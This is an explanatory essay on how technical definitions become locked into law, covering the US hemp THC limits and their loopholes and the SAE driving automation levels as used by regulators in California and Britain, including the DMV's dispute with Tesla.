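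Small accepts that a conservative limit helped to prevent drug use in the many countries that adopted it. A margin of safety also has some justification, because dealers know how to sift out the most potent parts of a plant. But by 2021 the limit was a clear case of lock-in. Legislators had kept reusing it, its author had moved on, and changing it meant reopening drug laws and perhaps international commitments. When the industry asked for a higher limit, a Canadian expert panel said it had not had time to study hemp in depth and recommended further expert advice, according to the Canadian Hemp Trade Association's *CHTA Response to the Expert Committee on the Legislative Review* (2024).

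### A chocolate bar by dry weight

The 2014 farm act applied the limit to the plant and its parts. The 2018 act removed hemp from the federal drug law and widened the definition to include "all derivatives, extracts, cannabinoids, isomers, acids, salts", as long as the delta-9 THC concentration was no more than 0.3 per cent by dry weight (quoted in Millard, 2019). This made it legal to extract cannabidiol (CBD) from hemp and sell it. CBD belongs to the same family of compounds as THC, the cannabinoids, but does not intoxicate. The change also meant that a limit written for plants now applied to food.

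A limit on concentration works for dried plants because it also limits the dose. In states that license marijuana shops, a common serving of THC is 10 milligrams. At 0.3 per cent, a person would have to consume 3.3 grams of dried hemp to get that much, which is enough for several joints. But 3.3 grams of chocolate is a single small piece. For a whole 50-gram bar, the limit is:

50 g × 0.003 = 0.15 g = 150 mg

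That is 15 servings in a product that federal law classed as hemp. The manufacturer could extract THC from a large quantity of legal hemp and mix it into the chocolate, so it didn't need a potent plant. Adding more sugar and cocoa raised the amount of THC the bar could legally contain.

Drinks are harder still, because the act does not explain how to find the dry weight of a liquid. A can of seltzer might hold 355 grams of liquid, of which 2 grams are not water. The can may contain 1,065 milligrams of THC if the limit applies to all the liquid, but only 6 milligrams if it applies to what remains after the water evaporates. An ordinary 10-milligram drink would be illegal under the second reading. CED Clinic's *Justice Department researcher questions 0.3 THC limit for hemp* reports a similar complaint about lotions and oils. The researcher traced the 0.3 per cent figure to a hypothetical remark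 in an article from the 1950s, but the 1976 paper is a much better documented source.

### What "delta-9" left out

Because the definition named only delta-9 THC, it left out two other routes to an intoxicating product.

Living cannabis contains most of its THC as an acid, THCA, which does not intoxicate. Heat turns THCA into THC, as *Delta9-THC determination by the EU official method* explains, so smoking or baking the plant supplies the missing step. The THC weighs about 87.7 per cent as much as the acid it came from. Take a batch of flowers with 0.2 per cent delta-9 THC and 20 per cent THCA:

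0.2 + 0.877 × 20 ≈ 17.7 per cent

Those flowers met the 0.3 per cent limit when sold but became strong marijuana when lit. The 2018 act required officials to account for this conversion when they tested crops before harvest, but sellers argued that the requirement applied to farmers and not to finished products. Within a year of the act, Millard's presentation listed the status of THCA as "under debate".

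Delta-8 THC has the same atoms as delta-9 in a slightly different arrangement and is somewhat weaker. Cannabis contains only traces of it, but manufacturers can make it from CBD with an acid, and the 2018 act had made CBD plentiful. The act's definition of hemp covered "derivatives" and "isomers" and set no limit on delta-8. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit adopted this reading in a trademark dispute over delta-8 vapes, and said that Congress would have to fix any loophole it had created by mistake.

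A large market followed, much of it in petrol stations and convenience stores, outside the rules for licensed marijuana shops. Hemp drink sales were an estimated $239 million in 2023 and more than $1 billion in 2025. For hemp cannabinoid products as a whole, Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, cites Jonathan Miller of the U.S. Hemp Roundtable, who gives figures of over $30 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs. These are probably at the high end, because the Roundtable is an industry coalition that was fighting a ban.

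### The 2025 redefinition

Congress changed the definition in November 2025, in the package that ended a government shutdown. The new text makes three main changes:

- The 0.3 per cent limit applies to total THC, including THCA.
- A finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar cannabinoids per container.
- Hemp excludes cannabinoids that the plant cannot make, and those that it can make but that someone manufactured outside it.

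The effect on some typical products is large:

| Product | 2018 definition | 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|
| 50 g chocolate bar with 100 mg of delta-9 THC | hemp, at 0.2% | not hemp, at 250 times the container limit |
| Flowers with 0.2% delta-9 THC and 20% THCA | hemp, as sellers read it | not hemp, at about 17.7% total THC |
| Vape with delta-8 THC made from CBD | hemp, according to the Ninth Circuit | not hemp, because of how it was made |
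| 30 g bottle of CBD oil with 0.05% THC | hemp | not hemp, at 37.5 times the container limit |

A limit in milligrams is the right kind of measure for a product because it controls the dose directly. But applying the limit to each container gives a month's supply the same allowance as a single sweet. The bottle of CBD oil holds 15 milligrams of THC. If it lasts 30 days, the user takes half a milligram a day, a twentieth of a common serving, yet the bottle exceeds the limit.

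All of this was due to take effect on 12 November 2026. On 2 September President Trump signed a bill that postponed most of it to 11 December (Hasse, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*, 2026). The delay was meant to give lawmakers time to write regulations instead of a ban, according to *Trump Signs Bill To Delay Hemp THC Product Ban* (Angell, 2026). Only the exclusion of cannabinoids that the plant cannot make took effect on the original date (NORML, *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect*, 2026). Delta-8 THC occurs in nature, so it remained outside the ban for another month. In early December the rest was still scheduled for the 11th, with no extra time for shops to sell their stock.

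### Who fought over it

Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky senator who had introduced the hemp bill behind the 2018 definition, pushed for the change in 2025. Rand Paul, the state's other senator, tried to remove it from the funding package and lost by 76 votes to 24. A year later, 14 Republican senators urged Trump to oppose any further delay. Kevin Sabet of Smart Approaches to Marijuana, a group that opposes legalisation, told Reed that the industry had "exploited a drafting error". That is a fair account of what Congress intended, though the sellers were following the words of the act.

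The Hemp Roundtable said the new limits would eliminate 95 per cent of the products in its market. It asked instead for age restrictions, manufacturing standards, accurate labels and a workable THC limit. Trump had taken a middle position in December 2025, ordering officials to work with Congress to keep suitable CBD products legal.

An industry that depends on a definition has a strong reason to defend it, and the people a change would hurt can point to specific farms, shops and jobs. In 2018 almost nobody sold THC drinks under the hemp definition. By 2026 a company that had legally built a business on them stood to lose its products, and its customers could face criminal penalties for possessing them. Even so, the industry won only a month's delay. Minnesota, whose own law allows low-dose hemp drinks and edibles, expects them to stay on sale, although many will no longer comply with federal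 law.

The redefinition changed which compounds count and added a limit for products, but it kept the 0.3 per cent limit for the plant. In November 2026 Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to replace the redefinition. *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban* (Cannabis Business Times, 2026) describes the bill as an attempt to regulate hemp products before the December deadline. It would set a minimum age of 21, require independent testing and ban smokable hemp flowers. It would also raise the THC limit for hemp to 1 per cent, the figure that Small recommends. One per cent of a 50-gram chocolate bar is 500 milligrams of THC, so the bill would still need a separate limit for food.

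## SAE levels of driving automation

Engineers devised the levels of driving automation to describe cars, just as Small devised the 0.3 per cent limit to sort plants. SAE International, a private association of engineers, publishes the levels in a document called J3016. The document "imposes no requirements", but regulators in California and elsewhere now use the levels to decide which vehicles need a permit.

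### The six levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of J3016, classifies each driving feature by how it divides the work between a person and the system. Three ideas underlie the levels:

- The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what appears on it. It excludes choosing a destination.
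- The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle. Either a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a stable stop.
- The operational design domain is the set of conditions that the manufacturer designed the feature for, such as motorways, daylight or low speeds.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
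|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | driver and system | driver | driver | limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | system | driver | driver | limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | system | system | a person ready to take over | limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | system | system | system | limited |
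| 5 | Full driving automation | system | system | system | unlimited |

The main legal line falls between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver must supervise at all times, while a Level 3 user may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. A higher level does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 car that can drive on open roads and in bad weather is much harder to build.

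An SAE level describes what the manufacturer designed a driving automation feature to do. SAE International does not measure the level because, in its view, no set of tests could conclusively verify one. A Level 5 car therefore remains Level 5 when it meets a road it cannot handle, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it, even though the test driver is doing much the same job as someone driving with a Level 2 feature.

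### The committee and its purpose

SAE's On-Road Automated Driving Committee writes J3016. Its members are volunteers who formally take part as individuals, not for their employers. For the 2021 edition, they worked with ISO in a group that included representatives from nine countries, according to SAE International. SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* names Barbara Wendling, a senior researcher at Quantitative Scientific Solutions, as the chair. The committee aimed to keep J3016 at a "high 'Constitution' level" and let other task forces write the more specific definitions, according to an interview published by SAE International (2021).

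SAE J3016 was meant to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative", but its listed purposes include "answering questions of scope" in laws and regulations. These aims are compatible if a legislature uses the levels only to decide which vehicles a law covers and sets the safety requirements separately. However, a vehicle's level depends partly on what its manufacturer intended, so that intention then helps determine whether the manufacturer is subject to the law.

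### From federal policy to state rules

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, published five levels of automation in 2013. The top level covered every car that could make a whole trip without a driver. SAE split that category into Levels 4 and 5 the following year. NHTSA replaced its levels with SAE's in the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016. The switch was easy because the 2013 levels were in a policy statement, and no statute depended on them. Heavy Duty Trucking credits the federal policy with making J3016 the de facto global standard.

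States then put the levels into binding law. A 2017 Nevada statute defines a fully autonomous vehicle as one designed to function at Level 4 or 5 under J3016. California's 2012 statute, passed before J3016 existed, used the word "autonomous". SAE advises against that word because people apply it to anything from simple driver assistance to full automation. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made the word more definite by tying it to Levels 3, 4 and 5 in its regulations.

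### Which edition the law means

The DMV's rules of April 2018 cited the September 2016 edition of J3016. SAE replaced that edition in June 2018 and revised the standard again in April 2021. The DMV eventually updated its citation to "J3016 (APR2021), as may be revised" (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.02*), which combines a static reference with a dynamic one. If SAE moved the line between Levels 2 and 3, a company could cite the date to argue that the old line still applied, and the DMV could cite "as may be revised" to argue that it did not.

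California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January 2026 text of the new testing rules, adds a definition of an "automated driving system" that names the April 2021 edition of SAE J3016 without mentioning revisions. This omission may soon matter in practice, since the ISO version of J3016, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

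So far, revisions to J3016 have done little harm to laws that cite an old edition. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014) fully defined only the three highest levels, but the numbering has stayed the same since. The 2021 edition clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4, which matters more in Nevada, where the definition starts at Level 4, than in California, where it starts at Level 3. It also defined remote driving and remote assistance, in which someone outside the vehicle drives it or gives it advice. California changed its definitions of these roles to match five years later, in 2026, after the industry complained that the DMV's draft differed from J3016, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

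### Two cars in San Francisco

Two cars can drive the same way and still be labelled with different SAE levels. Suppose two companies each send a car across San Francisco. Both cars steer, stop at red lights, brake for pedestrians and turn at junctions, and in each an attentive person takes the wheel once, when a delivery van blocks the lane. One company sells its feature to the public as Level 2, while the other is developing a robotaxi and calls its prototype Level 4.

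| Under California's rules | Sold as Level 2 | Level 4 prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to use the feature on public roads | none | testing permit |
| Person in the driver's seat | any licensed customer | a test driver whom the company designates |
| Report when the person takes over | none | every time under the old rules; since the 2026 rules, only after a system failure |
| Before members of the public can use it | no state approval | test mileage, a safety case and a further permit |

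(Federal orders separately require companies to report some crashes that involve Level 2 systems.)

The mileage requirement shows how much a company's obligations depend on the label. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires a company to test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. If 1,000 customers of the Level 2 company each drove 30 miles a day with the feature on, they would together pass 50,000 miles on the second day, and the company would not have to report any of those miles to the state.

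One reason to treat the cars differently is that the Level 2 company tells its customers that they are driving, and the law holds those customers responsible. Another is that manufacturers could hardly sell advanced driver assistance if every feature that steered in a city needed a testing permit. But pedestrians face much the same risk from both cars, and the Level 4 prototype has a trained person watching the road.

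### The DMV and Tesla

Tesla used the Level 2 label this way for its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) feature, which customers began testing on city streets in October 2020. That December, Tesla lawyer Eric Williams wrote to the DMV that neither FSD nor the company's simpler Autopilot "is an autonomous system", Carscoops reported. Tesla also told the DMV that FSD would remain at Level 2, according to ZEUS News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2*.

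The DMV agreed after demonstrations and advice from experts at the University of California, Berkeley. Its director, Steve Gordon, explained in a letter, quoted in techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*, that in a November 2020 demonstration the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". That reasoning does not fit J3016 well, because a prototype's failures do not change its level. It also gave companies a stronger case for testing a prototype without a permit when it drove worse.

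An essay in Robohub (2022) argued instead that California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver must cover unfinished systems that still need one, because otherwise the rules would cover nothing. The argument is convincing if Tesla was developing a system to drive without supervision, but J3016 leaves that question to the manufacturer. Tesla's lawyers described a Level 2 feature, while its website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

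In January 2022 the DMV told legislators that it was reconsidering its classification of Tesla's system. A different classification would have required Tesla to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and to report how often drivers disengaged the system, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

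Instead, the DMV pursued Tesla over its advertising. The Center for Auto Safety (2019) had asked it to investigate, pointing out that a state rule bars manufacturers from describing a vehicle as autonomous unless it meets the legal definition. In December 2025 the DMV announced that an administrative law judge had found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The DMV adopted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". By 17 February 2026 Tesla had stopped using that name in its California marketing and so avoided suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already added "(Supervised)" to the other name.

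The two outcomes are consistent, since a car that is not autonomous needs no permit and its maker should not advertise it as autonomous. But the DMV got no crash or disengagement reports from the advertising case.

The rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026 partly close the gap. The January text covers a test vehicle that is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5, so a prototype designed for those levels is now covered even if it performs poorly. To classify a vehicle, the DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage. It could therefore use a manufacturer's public promises as evidence against claims in its private letters. The DMV also dropped disengagement reports, which it said gave little insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers.

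These changes had not altered Tesla's position by August 2026. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reported that month that Full Self-Driving was still Level 2 and the driver was still responsible.

### Great Britain's own test

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent more than three years on automated vehicles. They borrowed much of SAE's vocabulary, including "dynamic driving task" and "operational design domain", but advised against tying the law to a level. They explained in their full report that the levels describe what designers intend, whereas a regulator has to verify that a vehicle is safe enough for its user to stop paying attention. The commissions had also found that people, even those working in the field, understood the levels in very different ways.

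They chose the term "self-driving" partly because SAE rejects it. The term had no technical meaning in J3016, so it could be given a legal one.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission disagreed with J3016 mainly about Level 3, where the user need not watch the road but should still notice an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a summary of their report, objects that even fully engaged drivers often fail to deal with a blowout. Research also shows that people are worse at monitoring a task passively than at doing it. The commissions therefore recommended that a feature count as self-driving only if it drives safely and legally without anyone monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives.

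The vehicle may still prompt the user to take over, but it must use signals that the user can see, hear and feel, allow enough time to respond, and reduce the danger if the user does not respond, at least by stopping in its lane. Reviews suggest that ten seconds may be enough time. The British test therefore divides Level 3 features. A motorway feature that relies on the user only to respond to these prompts could pass, while one that also relies on the user to notice a burst tyre would fail. The Level 2 car in San Francisco would fail because someone has to watch the road.

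Parliament largely followed this advice in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it was designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally, so design intent alone is not enough. Officials assess the vehicle's capability before they authorise it. Ministers must publish safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. After authorisation, a company is responsible for the way the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for it. The Act also lets ministers reserve certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles.

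How strict the test will be is still unknown, and the Act leaves officials to decide how much evidence is enough. Assessing capability will take far more expertise than reading a manufacturer's description. In 2025 the government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into operation in the second half of 2027.

### One car, several descriptions

Other countries still regulate by level. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Volkswagen's Chinese business had received a Level 3 test permit in Hefei. A British official could not tell from that permit whether the car was self-driving, because some Level 3 features could pass the British test and others could not. Statistics are also harder to compare, because crash counts for "Level 3 vehicles" and "self-driving vehicles" would cover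 different cars.

A common level would not remove all these differences. The Law Commissions noted that German law expected the user of an automated car to respond to "obvious circumstances" and that French law expected a response to emergency vehicles, while J3016 mentions evident failures of the vehicle. Two countries could both classify a car as Level 3 and still disagree about whether its user may wear headphones. Because British law shares SAE's underlying concepts, a manufacturer can probably reuse much of its engineering evidence in Britain.

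Drivers have more reason to be confused, because they see the product name, not the legal category. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla had renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading. In the United States it is still "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".
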